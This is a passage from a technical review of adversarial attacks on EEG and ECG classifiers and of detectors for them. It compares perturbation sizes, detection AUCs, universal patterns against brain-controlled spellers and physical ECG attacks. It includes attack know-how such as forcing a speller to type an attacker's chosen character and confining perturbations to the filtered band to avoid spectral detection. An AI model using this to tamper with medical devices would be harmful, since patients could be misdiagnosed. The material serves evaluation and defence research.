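Chen and Wu's first dataset contains the responses of 16 people to good or bad feedback from a brain-controlled speller, in 1.3-second windows of 56 channels. The second contains recordings of nine people imagining four kinds of movement, in two-second windows of 22 channels. Chen and Wu used three networks, EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN. On clean recordings, their accuracy was 66–68% for feedback (two classes) and 44–45% for imagined movement (four classes).

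Every attack had an L∞ cap of 0.1 on the standardised signal, or 2 µV on a channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV. FGSM changed every value by the full 0.1. A feedback window has 56 × 260 = 14,560 values, so changing each by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.1 × √14,560 ≈ 12.07, which matches the norm reported for EEGNet.

All three attacks reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. CW's perturbations had L2 norms 8 to 19 times smaller than FGSM's, giving an SPR of roughly 38–46 dB, compared with 20 dB for FGSM. The table shows the norms in standard deviations and the AUCs in the order dropout, LID, Mahalanobis.

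| Dataset and network | L2 norm, FGSM | L2 norm, CW | AUC, FGSM | AUC, PGD | AUC, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, EEGNet | 12.07 | 1.16 | 0.92, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.70, 0.82, 0.85 |
| Feedback, DeepCNN | 11.88 | 1.31 | 0.93, 0.89, 0.71 | 0.98, 0.90, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Feedback, ShallowCNN | 12.00 | 1.37 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.91, 0.92 |
| Movement, EEGNet | 7.50 | 0.39 | 0.67, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.66, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.56, 0.72, 0.69 |
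| Movement, DeepCNN | 7.45 | 0.92 | 0.73, 0.77, 0.64 | 0.88, 0.56, 0.75 | 0.63, 0.80, 0.82 |
| Movement, ShallowCNN | 7.42 | 0.77 | 0.61, 0.82, 0.71 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.58, 0.78, 0.80 |

The best detector's AUC was lower for CW than for PGD in all six rows, and lower than for FGSM in five. No detector was best in every case. Dropout uncertainty separated FGSM from clean recordings almost perfectly on one network (AUC 0.997), but had an AUC of 0.61 on the same kind of network with the other dataset.

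These AUCs come from conditions that favoured the detectors. Chen and Wu trained and tested each detector on the same attack, with the same budget and target network, though the test person was not in the training set. They also kept only attacks that had fooled the classifier. A deployed detector would rarely be trained on examples that so closely match the attacks it has to detect.

Perturbation size and attack method change together, so the results do not show how detectability depends on size alone. Mahalanobis distance detected CW better than FGSM in four of the six rows, even though CW's perturbations were smaller. This is probably because CW stops soon after the classifier's answer changes, which leaves the features between two classes and far from either centre, while FGSM can push them well into the wrong class. To isolate the effect of size, an evaluator could run PGD at budgets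 from 0.01 to 0.1 standard deviations and compare it with CW at equal L2 norms.

### Same size, less detectable

Chen and Wu also tested transfer attacks. They trained a substitute network on the target's outputs, used FGSM on the substitute and applied the perturbation to the target. The budget was still 0.1 and the L2 norms were the same as for direct FGSM, but the detectors did much worse. LID had the highest AUC in all 18 combinations of dataset, target and substitute, with values from 0.57 to 0.87. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.56 in 17 of them.

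Part of the drop comes from failed attacks. The detection test included only successful direct attacks, but for transfer attacks it included every perturbed recording that the target had classified correctly before the perturbation. On the feedback data, a ShallowCNN substitute lowered EEGNet's accuracy only from 66% to 58%. If the attack corrected no errors, it changed about 12% of the correct answers, so EEGNet still correctly classified most of the perturbed recordings the detector had to find. LID's AUC on this test was 0.59. With an EEGNet substitute, accuracy fell to 14%, which means about 79% of the attacks worked under the same assumption, and LID's AUC was 0.77.

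A perturbation that barely changes the network's last layer is usually harmless and hard to detect with a check based on that layer. Evaluators should therefore report detection separately for successful and failed attacks. Missing a failed attack does not cause a wrong diagnosis, though a hospital investigating tampering would still want to know about the attack.

### Attacks missing from the training data

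Chen and Wu trained the detectors on FGSM and tested them on PGD and CW. On PGD, the best AUC for each network was still 0.88 or higher. On CW, dropout uncertainty had an AUC below 0.5, worse than guessing, in five of six cases. On the feedback data, its AUCs were 0.31, 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.70, 0.77 and 0.75 when the training examples came from CW.

Each pair of figures adds up to almost exactly 1, so the uncertainty score separated CW from clean recordings equally well, but in the opposite direction. FGSM probably made the networks give wrong answers with high confidence, with less variation between passes than on clean recordings, and the detector learned to treat low uncertainty as a sign of attack. CW leaves a recording near the decision boundary, where small changes to the network can reverse the answer, so uncertainty is high. A detector that flagged both unusually low and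 unusually high uncertainty might catch both attacks, but with more false alarms.

Training on FGSM instead of CW affected the other two detectors less, lowering AUC by less than 0.02 for Mahalanobis distance and by at most 0.09 for LID. Both often had lower AUCs on CW than on FGSM, but most of that gap remained even after training on CW.

Detectors trained on direct FGSM attacks differed in the same way when Chen and Wu tested them on transfer attacks. The AUC of dropout uncertainty fell below 0.5 in 13 of 18 combinations, while LID's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value when the training set included transfer examples.

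The table's score of 0.56 for LID on PGD attacks against the DeepCNN movement network may come from tuning. LID got that score after training on PGD, but it scored 0.78 on the same attacks after training on FGSM. A detector would not normally do better after training on a different attack, so the 0.56 is weak evidence that these perturbations are hard to find.

### Is a larger perturbation easier to detect?

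Few published tests on ECG or EEG, even from 2025 and 2026, vary the perturbation size and measure detection. Results on images conflict. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that detectors were more accurate on larger perturbations of cancer images. But in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (2025), the accuracy of three existing detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, fell by up to 27% as attacks grew stronger. All the training examples had the same perturbation size. Larger perturbations may have moved the features into regions that the detectors had learned to classify as normal.

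The closest ECG evidence comes from ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify the same recording. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* measured uncertainty in ensembles of three networks as the entropy of their average output minus the average entropy of their separate outputs. This difference is large when the networks confidently disagree. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each ensemble marked as uncertain on the PhysioNet 2017 recordings, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The researchers trained the networks in the diversified ensemble to use different features and frequency bands from one another.

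| Ensemble and attack | Clean | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | ε = 75 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PGD | 14% | 17% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Ordinary, smooth | 14% | 17% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| Diversified, PGD | 20% | 42% | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Diversified, smooth | 20% | 32% | 67% | 69% | 66% |

The ordinary ensemble was no more likely to mark its wrong answers as uncertain when the perturbation budget increased tenfold. The diversified ensemble marked many more of its wrong answers at ε = 50 than at ε = 10, but the share then levelled off. On 12-lead recordings under PGD, however, the ordinary ensemble marked 27% of its wrong answers as uncertain at the smallest budget and 49% at the largest. These shares leave out correct answers that the ensemble also marked as uncertain, so they are not AUCs.

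The PGD attack in the table targeted all three networks in turn, while the version in the paper's 2022 preprint targeted only the first. At ε = 50, the share of wrong answers marked as uncertain fell from 34% in the preprint to 16% in the table for the ordinary ensemble, but rose from 43% to 68% for the diversified ensemble. Neither version of the attack tried to make the networks agree, and tests against attackers who are unaware of the detector overstate the protection it gives.

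*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which studies tampering with a surgical robot, offers a good way to report the effect of size. It increases the injected change in logarithmic steps, measures the AUC on separate sessions at each step, and defines the detection floor as the smallest size at which the AUC reaches 0.9. An ECG tester could do the same in microvolts. Detection can get worse as attacks grow, so the tester should report the AUC at every size tested as well as the floor.

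The definition of an attack can also hide poor detection of small changes. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* (2026), which covers medical sensors, counts any deviation below 0.5 standard deviations as normal. This avoids penalising a detector for changes within ordinary physiological variation. But every perturbation in Chen and Wu's study was at most a fifth of that threshold, so a detector could miss all of them and still get a perfect score under this rule.

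### False seizure alarms that random passes do not repeat

Mohammadi and Zarei used dropout differently in their tests of seizure detectors. They ran each recording through the detector five times with dropout on and counted the share of passes, φ, that gave a seizure probability of 0.8 or higher. They then measured certainty as |2φ − 1|, which is 1 when all passes fall on the same side of that threshold and 0 when they split evenly.

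On clean recordings, the random passes repeated nearly all of EEGNet's false alarms, with an average φ of 1.00 on the main dataset. When FGSM caused the false alarms, EEGNet's average φ during them fell to about 0.59 at ε = 0.01, 0.02 at ε = 0.05 and 0.01 at ε = 0.10. SeizureTransformer's fell from 0.76 to 0.08 at ε = 0.01 and to about 0.01 at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10. Average certainty over all samples changed by no more than 0.006.

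The two findings are compatible because certainty measures only whether the random passes agree with one another. If φ is 0.01, almost every pass outputs "no seizure" and certainty is 0.98, even though the detector has raised an alarm. A useful check would therefore compare the ordinary output with the random passes and flag any alarm that few of them repeat. Before choosing a cut-off, an evaluator would need to know how often the passes repeat alarms for real seizures. The check cannot help with hidden seizures, because they produce no alarm.

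Another reason for caution is that the random passes apparently did not respond to FGSM as they did to electrode-contact noise. At ε = 0.05, the hiding version of FGSM suppressed nearly all of EEGNet's detections, but certainty during seizures changed by only 0.001. Electrode-contact noise of 200 µV suppressed detections almost as completely, and certainty during seizures rose from 0.946 to about 1.000, as expected if every pass now predicted no seizure. Dropout may have disrupted the FGSM perturbation, or the passes may have run on input without it. In the second case, the low φ for provoked alarms would not be evidence of how detectable the attack is. Anyone repeating the test should confirm that the random passes receive the attacked signal.

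### Detection in white noise

A simplified case shows how much a detector gains from knowing what to look for. Suppose that a clean recording is white Gaussian noise, meaning n independent values with a standard deviation of σ, and that an attack adds a perturbation δ. If the detector knows δ, the best test is to multiply each sample by the matching value of δ and add up the results:

score = Σ xᵢδᵢ

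On clean recordings the score averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ‖δ‖₂, where ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm. The attack raises the average to ‖δ‖₂² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The separation in standard deviations, the same d′ as in the reader studies, is:

d′ (known pattern) = ‖δ‖₂ / σ

The earlier conversion, d′ = √2 · z(AUC), then gives the AUC. Detectability depends only on the perturbation's L2 norm, so a spike and a faint ripple with equal norms are equally easy to detect.

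A detector that does not know the pattern can measure the recording's total energy, Σ xᵢ². On clean recordings this averages nσ², with a standard deviation of σ²√(2n), and the attack adds about ‖δ‖₂² to it. For small perturbations:

d′ (energy) ≈ ‖δ‖₂² / (σ²√(2n))

One of Chen and Wu's movement windows has 22 × 256 = 5,632 values. The next table shows the formulas' results for the perturbations they computed against EEGNet.

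| Attack | L2 norm in units of σ | AUC, known pattern | AUC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.50 | above 0.999 | 0.65 |
| CW | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In these windows, a perturbation with a known pattern reaches a d′ of 1 at an L2 norm of σ, and one with an unknown pattern reaches it at 10.3σ. The ratio between the two norms grows with the fourth root of n, so unknown patterns are harder to detect, relative to known ones, in longer recordings.

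An energy test would do even worse in practice than in the table because it needs the exact clean power. A perturbation of 0.1 standard deviations at every sample raises the power by only 1%, and EEG power commonly varies by more than that from one window to the next. If the software standardises each window separately after the attack, every window has the same power, so the test cannot detect the perturbation.

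Averaging trials can reveal a pattern that repeats. If the same δ appears at the same point in N trials, the average keeps δ and reduces the noise to σ/√N. This raises d′ by a factor of √N for a test that knows the pattern, and by a factor of N for an energy test on the average. A repeated pattern as small as the CW perturbation in the table would reach an energy d′ of 1 after about 700 trials. Averaging also preserves the brain's response to a stimulus, so the detector needs an average of clean trials for comparison. FGSM, PGD and CW compute a new perturbation for each recording, so their perturbations may mostly cancel out in the average.

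Real EEG is not white. It has more power at low frequencies, and neighbouring channels rise and fall together. For a single channel with steady background activity, the known-pattern formula becomes:

d′² = Σ over frequencies (perturbation energy / average background energy)

A perturbation is therefore easier to detect at frequencies where the background is weak. If the EEG has 1/100 as much power at 35 Hz as at 5 Hz, a sine wave at 35 Hz has ten times the d′ of one with the same amplitude at 5 Hz. Smooth perturbations are harder to detect because they put most of their power at frequencies where the background is strong.

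Filtering the data before an attack can make perturbations even easier to detect. Chen and Wu filtered the movement data to 4–40 Hz before the attack, but the sampling rate allows frequencies up to 64 Hz. If a perturbation's power were spread evenly up to 64 Hz, 44% of it would fall outside the filtered band, where the recording has almost no power, and a simple spectral test could detect it. An attacker could avoid this by restricting the perturbation to 4–40 Hz.

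Detectors can exceed the white-noise figures on real recordings. LID's AUC for CW on these windows was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for a known pattern in white noise. The formulas don't account for the uneven background of real recordings. They also assume that δ is independent of the recording, but an attack fits each perturbation to the recording to shift the network's features.

### From AUC to false alarms per day

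A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. One that checks two-second windows makes 43,200 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% gives 432 false alarms. For comparison, Mohammadi and Zarei's seizure detectors gave between 11 and 74 false alarms a day on clean recordings from their main dataset. With the 227-millisecond windows used for the surgical robot, a 1% rate would mean about 158 false alarms an hour.

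The next table converts AUC into the share of attacked windows caught, if clean and attacked scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

| AUC | Caught at 1% false positives (432 a day) | Caught at one false alarm a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 22% |

Real scores may not follow this model, especially at the extremes. A few clean windows with very high scores hardly affect the AUC, but they can force the threshold so high that the detector misses most attacks. Evaluators should therefore report the measured detection rate at a stated false-positive rate.

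The value of an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. If one window in 10,000 is under attack, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 and a 1% false-positive rate catches about two attacked windows a day and raises 432 false alarms. Requiring three flagged windows in a row would reduce the false alarms, but by less than it would if errors were independent, because a loose electrode can disturb many consecutive windows.

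The threshold can be unstable. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) tests detectors for tampering with ECG and optical pulse recordings. Across five training runs differing only in random seed, the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure that needs no threshold, varied by at most 0.02 in either direction. But when the researchers set the threshold to maximise the F1 score, one detector's false-alarm rate on normal windows varied by up to 23 percentage points in either direction. Four of the six detectors also flagged windows with artefacts or false monitor alarms more often than ordinary normal windows, so a test on ordinary windows alone would underestimate the false alarms in a hospital.

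Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of clean data. Chen and Wu's movement dataset has 5,184 windows, so one false positive would correspond to about eight a day. To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives no more than one false alarm a day, an evaluator would need about 130,000 independent clean windows with no false alarms. That would be three days of recording if every window were independent. In practice, the evaluator would need considerably more, recorded from many people and with the usual artefacts left in.

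## Perturbations made without the recording in hand

FGSM, PGD and CW need the complete recording to compute a perturbation. An attacker can use them on stored files, but a live recording is over by the time the perturbation is ready. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked three EEG networks with a separate perturbation for each trial, a short stretch of EEG around one event. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, pointed out that such perturbations come too late for a live signal and instead computed a single pattern in advance. As Bagley and colleagues note, an attacker who uses such a universal perturbation doesn't need to see the trial under attack.

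A fixed pattern must work on recordings the attacker has never seen, pass through the device's filters and tolerate uncertain timing. Each of these requirements usually forces the attacker to use a larger amplitude or accept a lower success rate.

### Why a fixed pattern needs more amplitude

An attack fitted to a recording follows that recording's own gradient. A fixed pattern has to follow an average of many gradients, which partly cancel. For small changes with an L2 budget of ε:

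average effect of fitted perturbations = ε · G

average effect of the best fixed pattern = ε · G · √c

Here G is the L2 norm of the gradient, assumed to be the same for all recordings, and c is the average cosine similarity between two recordings' gradients. The value of c is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A fixed pattern therefore needs 1/√c times the amplitude for the same average effect, or twice the amplitude if c is 0.25 and five times if c is 0.04. A low c for ECGs would fit Jia and Liao's finding that 10 µV is too little for a universal perturbation.

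Even against a two-class linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, a fixed pattern is less effective than perturbations fitted to each recording. The fixed pattern shifts every score in the same direction, so it can turn "left hand" into "right hand" or the reverse, but not both. At a large enough amplitude, the classifier assigns every recording to the same class, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Fitted perturbations can push each recording toward the wrong class, which reduces balanced accuracy to zero.

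Filtering limits the frequencies the attacker can use. Suppose half the power of a linear classifier's weights lies at frequencies that the device removes before classification. A perturbation that ignores the filter then needs twice the amplitude to have the same effect as without filtering, while one recomputed for the remaining frequencies needs 1.4 times the amplitude.

Uncertain timing mainly weakens fast patterns. If the timing error is spread evenly over J seconds and the classifier expects a response at a fixed moment, the average effect of a component at frequency f shrinks by this factor:

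sin(πfJ) / (πfJ)

With J = 0.2 seconds, a 1 Hz component keeps 94% of its effect and a 5 Hz component keeps none. Poor timing weakens slow components less, but many filters remove them. Classifiers that detect a rhythm anywhere in the window are easier to attack because their output depends less on exactly when the pattern starts.

### Two kinds of brain-controlled speller

*Tiny noise, big mistakes* tested fixed patterns on two kinds of speller. One kind, the P300 speller, flashes the rows and columns of a grid of characters. About 250–500 milliseconds after a flash of the row or column containing the character the user wants, a positive wave called the P300 appears in the EEG. The speller picks the row and column with the strongest response. The attack adds a 350-millisecond pattern to the EEG after flashes of the row and column containing the character the attacker wants. It computes the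 pattern by scaling the gradients of many training trials to the same length and adding them, much as in the formula above.

The main test used recordings from two people, with 100 test characters per person, and the attacker targeted each of the 36 characters. The noise column gives the speller's accuracy under random noise with the same energy as the pattern.

| Person, flashes per row or column | SPR during pattern | SPR overall | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Attacker's character chosen |
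|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 | 20.8 dB | 25.8 dB | 64% | 65% | 82.5% |
| A, 15 | 21.0 dB | 25.9 dB | 91% | 92% | 95.0% |
| B, 5 | 25.2 dB | 30.2 dB | 79% | 79% | 71.3% |
| B, 15 | 25.6 dB | 30.5 dB | 93% | 91% | 90.7% |

The random noise had almost no effect, so the attack succeeded because of the pattern's shape and timing. The budget was the same for both people, but relative to each person's EEG, the pattern was about 1.7 times as large for A as for B. This may be why the attack worked better on A, though two people are too few to tell.

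Eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis, provide a better test of whether amplitude explains the differences. They all had an SPR between 22.2 and 23.1 dB during the pattern, but the attacker's success rate ranged from 3% (about chance) to 100%. Two patients had the same SPR (22.9 dB) and perfect clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded 17% of the time on one and 96% on the other. The amplitudes were nearly equal, so the differences must have come from the patients' EEG and the classifiers trained on it.

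The second kind is the flickering speller described earlier, which relies on rhythms called steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs). Its 40 characters flicker at rates from 8 to 15.8 Hz, and the speller picks the character whose rate best matches the EEG. The researchers chose the eight of 35 people with the best clean accuracy. They stopped enlarging each pattern when the SPR fell to about 25 dB, which corresponds to a pattern of 1.1 µV RMS on a channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV. The next table shows the speller's accuracy with two kinds of noise at 25 dB, then how often the attack produced the character the attacker wanted. The last column gives results for the same patterns against a different classifier.

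| Subject | SPR of pattern | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | Accuracy, random sine wave | Attack success | Attack success, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.3 dB | 88% | 71% | 58% | 92% |
| 4 | 25.7 dB | 90% | 68% | 95% | 100% |
| 12 | 25.5 dB | 90% | 78% | 75% | 97% |
| 22 | 25.1 dB | 79% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| 25 | 26.7 dB | 89% | 84% | 17% | 90% |
| 26 | 24.8 dB | 88% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
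| 32 | 24.9 dB | 87% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 34 | 25.9 dB | 79% | 48% | 100% | 98% |

The resistance of subjects 3 and 25, which the researchers attribute to individual differences, depended on the combination of person and classifier. The same patterns, at the same SPR, succeeded at least 90% of the time on both people when the speller used the second classifier. That classifier was also more accurate on subject 3 without an attack (98% versus 88%) and much less affected by the random sine wave (96% versus 71%), so neither clean accuracy nor resistance to noise predicted robustness here.

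The sine wave is a better control for this speller than Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise spreads its energy over many frequencies, while the attack concentrates on the flicker rate of one character. A sine wave at a random flicker rate cut subject 34's accuracy from 80% to 48%, so some of the damage comes from putting the energy at a frequency the speller uses. Bian, Meng and Wu (2022), in *SSVEP-based brain-computer interfaces are vulnerable to square wave attacks*, later used another simple periodic signal, the square wave, against this type of interface.

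The attack's success on the P300 speller, which relies on a response at a set time after each flash, fell quickly as the pattern was delayed. Delays had little effect on the attack against the SSVEP speller. P300 patterns computed from one patient almost never worked on another, while SSVEP patterns usually did, probably because everyone's EEG follows the same flicker rates.

### One pattern for a whole EEG network

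Liu and colleagues attacked EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on three tasks: recognising P300 responses, distinguishing good from bad feedback, and classifying four imagined movements. They optimised a single pattern over all the training trials, with an L∞ cap of 0.2. For the feedback and imagined-movement tasks, the cap is 0.2 standard deviations, which is 4 µV on a channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV. The P300 software instead subtracts the mean and divides by 10, so the same cap is 2 µV if the recordings were in microvolts.

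When the test person was not in the training data, the patterns reduced balanced accuracy from 62–69% to 50% on the two-class tasks and from 44–47% to 25% on imagined movement. These are the scores of a classifier that always gives the same answer, as the linear case predicts. Ordinary accuracy on the P300 task fell to 17–19%, far below chance, because the networks labelled nearly every trial as the rarer class.

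Gaussian noise clipped at the same cap left balanced accuracy at 62–70% on the two-class tasks and 38–44% on imagined movement. The noise's SPR works out at about 17 dB on a standardised signal. The patterns had SPRs of 17.7–23.5 dB, so they lowered accuracy more with less power.

The attack could have succeeded with a smaller cap, at least on the P300 task. Without a penalty on size, the patterns had SPRs of 14.5–14.9 dB and reduced average accuracy to 17.2%. An L2 penalty roughly halved their amplitude, raising the SPRs to 19.9–21.2 dB, and average accuracy was still only 17.9%. One published SPR, 53.76 dB for a pattern against DeepCNN, is probably a misprint, because it is about 36 dB above the value for the same network with an L2 penalty.

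Liu and colleagues also used patterns computed on the three networks to attack older classifiers, which combine spatial filters with logistic regression. The table shows balanced accuracy at three caps, first with random noise and then as a range over the three patterns.

| Task | Clean | Cap 0.05: noise, patterns | Cap 0.10: noise, patterns | Cap 0.20: noise, patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 73% | 73%, 70–73% | 73%, 65–71% | 73%, 56–68% |
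| Feedback | 65% | 65%, 64–65% | 65%, 64–65% | 65%, 64% |
| Imagined movement | 58% | 57%, 42–52% | 42%, 28–32% | 27%, 26–30% |

Amplitude had a clear effect on the P300 results, but the feedback classifier's performance barely changed even at the largest cap. For imagined movement, random noise at 0.20 did as much damage as the computed patterns, so only the results at smaller caps show that the pattern matters.

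Using the same waveform on every channel makes a pattern simpler but weaker. When trained and tested on the same people, ShallowCNN classified imagined movement with 74% accuracy. Separate waveforms for each channel cut this to 25%, while a shared waveform left it at 74%. The network probably relies on differences between channels, and a shared waveform cancels out when one channel is subtracted from another. Software that subtracts the average of all channels would also remove a shared waveform.

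With targeted patterns added, the networks assigned 83–100% of trials to the attacker's chosen class, including trials they would have put there anyway. EEGNet, for example, already labelled 66% of clean P300 trials as non-targets, and the attack raised that to 96%. An evaluator should also report the clean rate, or count only trials that belong to other classes.

### Fixed and fitted perturbations compared

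Chen and Wu's detection study, from the previous section, used the same imagined-movement dataset and the same three types of network, with similar clean accuracy. It therefore allows a fairly close comparison with attacks fitted to each trial. The SPRs for CW below are calculated from the published L2 norms, assuming a standardised signal with an average power of 1.

| Network | Fixed pattern: SPR, accuracy | CW, fitted: SPR, accuracy |
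|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 23.5 dB, 25% | 45.7 dB, below 0.5% |
| DeepCNN | 17.9 dB, 25% | 38.2 dB, below 0.5% |
| ShallowCNN | 17.8 dB, 25% | 39.8 dB, below 0.5% |

The fixed patterns were 10 to 13 times as large as the CW perturbations and still left accuracy higher. CW searches for the smallest effective perturbation, which Liu and colleagues did not do, so the ratio overstates how much larger a perturbation must be when it is fixed in advance. FGSM, like CW, reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, and it did so at 20 dB, which is within the amplitude range of the fixed patterns. Most of the difference between 25% and 0.5% must therefore come from fitting the perturbation to the trial rather than from its size.

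### Duration as a second kind of size

Chen and colleagues tested fixed ECG patterns in software. They computed each pattern from one recording, passed it through filters for baseline drift and mains interference, then added it to 100 other recordings of the same class, with 200 random time shifts. The success rate averaged 99.6% across the 12 pairs of true and target class, and ranged from 97.5% to 100%. Their fitted attacks on the same network, described earlier, succeeded in 95–100% of cases, depending on the pair and the measure of perturbation size.

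Fixing the pattern in advance thus does not appear to make the attack less successful, but it may have required a much larger perturbation. Chen and colleagues set a minimum size for every pattern, large enough for it to work under most time shifts and on unseen recordings, and they do not report the resulting amplitudes. Each pattern was also meant for recordings of one class, so the attacker would have to know the patient's true rhythm.

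In another test, Chen and colleagues shortened the pattern from 30 seconds to 5 seconds in 5-second steps. In most cases the success rate fell considerably, but it fell slowly or hardly at all when the target was "other rhythm", which covers many different kinds of trace. It also fell more slowly when the target was atrial fibrillation, possibly because the network classifies the whole recording as atrial fibrillation if any part of it shows the condition.

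If a linear classifier's weights have the same magnitude throughout the recording, a perturbation's effect on the score is proportional to its amplitude times its duration, so a shorter perturbation needs a larger amplitude to have the same effect. The table gives four perturbations of the 30-second ECG from earlier sections, which has a standard deviation of 200 µV. All four change the score by the same amount.

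| Duration | Amplitude needed | SPR while it lasts | SPR over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10 µV | 26.0 dB | 26.0 dB |
| 15 s | 20 µV | 20.0 dB | 23.0 dB |
| 10 s | 30 µV | 16.5 dB | 21.2 dB |
| 5 s | 60 µV | 10.5 dB | 18.2 dB |

In the last row, an SPR over the whole recording understates the size of the five-second perturbation by 7.8 dB. A clinician who looks at those five seconds sees the full 60 µV. The effect is smaller in the P300 results, where the overall SPR was about 5 dB higher than the SPR during the pattern because the pattern was present for about a third of the time.

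The attacker's success also depends on the number of copies. Raising the number of flashes from 5 to 15 increased the copies of the P300 pattern per character from 10 to 30, and the attacker's success on person B rose from 71% to 91% even though the SPR hardly changed. For short or repeated patterns, a report should therefore give the duration of one copy, the number of copies per decision, and the SPR both while the pattern lasts and over the whole input.

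### Patterns shorter than a heartbeat

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, attacked a network that classifies heartbeats one at a time. They computed two "adversarial beats", patterns shorter than a heartbeat. One was meant to make the network classify any heartbeat as a premature beat from the upper chambers (class S), and the other as one from the lower chambers (class V).

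The published amplitudes are fractions of a heartbeat's height, because the software rescales every beat to run from 0 to 1. If a beat spans 1 mV from its lowest point to its highest, an amplitude of 0.1875 is about 188 µV and 0.4 is 400 µV. Both are far larger than the 10 µV limit in Han and colleagues' attack, and 400 µV is taller than a typical P wave. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that an ECG specialist would notice the change.

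| Target class | Peak amplitude | L2 norm | Success in simulation | Extra beats of target class per 40 attempts, physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.1875 | 1.44 | 65.4% | 4.8 |
| V | 0.4000 | 5.51 | 56.2% | 3.1 |

Ono and colleagues' algorithm kept reducing the amplitude as long as the success rate stayed above a chosen threshold. The threshold was 65% for class S, and they lowered it for class V because reaching 65% would have taken too large a pattern. The success rates therefore largely reflect the thresholds, so the lower rate at the higher amplitude does not mean that larger perturbations work less well. The amplitudes show that class V was harder to imitate.

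The V pattern's L2 norm implies 14.6 times the energy of the S pattern. Its higher peak accounts for a factor of only 4.6, so the remaining factor of 3.2 must come from a longer or fuller waveform.

The physical test used the live ECG of one volunteer with no known heart disorder, with ten two-minute trials for each pattern and ten without an attack. Ono and colleagues scaled the patterns to the volunteer's heartbeats, so their amplitude relative to the beat should have been about the same as in the simulation. But the S pattern caused the classifier to label only 4.8 more beats as its target class per 40 attempts (12%), and the V pattern only 3.1 (8%). Even the increase for class S is uncertain, because the classifier mislabelled an average of 11.6 normal beats as class S in each trial without an attack.

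A smaller intended amplitude can't explain this drop, but several other things differed between the two tests. The simulation drew its beats from a public database, with equal numbers from all five classes, while the volunteer's beats were all normal. The pattern's length depended on the average interval between beats, so it didn't fit every beat exactly. The rescaling can also weaken a pattern that lands on the tallest peak. A V pattern whose maximum falls on that peak increases the beat's range from 1 to 1.4, and rescaling then shrinks the whole beat by 29%.

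Counting only target-class beats also understates the damage from the V pattern. The classifier labelled about 48 beats per trial as abnormal under this attack, compared with 12 without it, but assigned only about three of the 48 to class V, the target.

### Later tests on EEG

In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) tested seizure detectors with interference not optimised against any classifier. They scaled recorded interference to a range similar to the EEG's and added it to the test recordings before filtering. If similar ranges mean similar power, the SPR was about 0 dB, and the interference had roughly 300 times the power of the SSVEP patterns, relative to the signal.

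A 10 Hz sine wave cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 99.2% to 36.8%. Noise confined to 4–7 Hz cut it to 20%, because the network classified every recording as a seizure. Logistic regression had 47.2% accuracy with the sine wave and 67.2% with the noise, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 83.2% and 20%. Accuracy therefore depended on both the form of the interference and the type of classifier, even at this amplitude. Interference as large as the EEG may also change a human reader's answer, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of small adversarial perturbations.

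*Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* includes physical constraints in its model of the attack. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) applies a fixed filter to each trial instead of adding the same waveform to all of them. It describes universal perturbations as more convenient than fitted ones but less effective. Its filter has a similar trade-off, because limiting the distortion weakens the attack.

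A budget in microvolts does not suit such a filter, because the change it makes grows with the signal's amplitude. If a filter alters a channel by 5% of its amplitude, the change is 1 µV RMS when the channel's standard deviation is 20 µV and 3 µV RMS when the standard deviation rises to 60 µV during a seizure. The SPR is 26 dB in both cases.

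## How defences change the perturbation size an attack needs

A defence that works forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation for the same success rate, which moves the success curve towards larger budgets. The best-known example is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked examples so that it resists them. It puts an attack inside the usual training problem:

minimise over θ the average of max{ L(f(x + δ; θ), y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

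Here θ is the network's weights and ε is the training budget. At each step, FGSM or PGD searches for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss L most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked recording. The label y stays the same, so the network learns to output y despite the perturbation.

### Why resistance can cost clean accuracy

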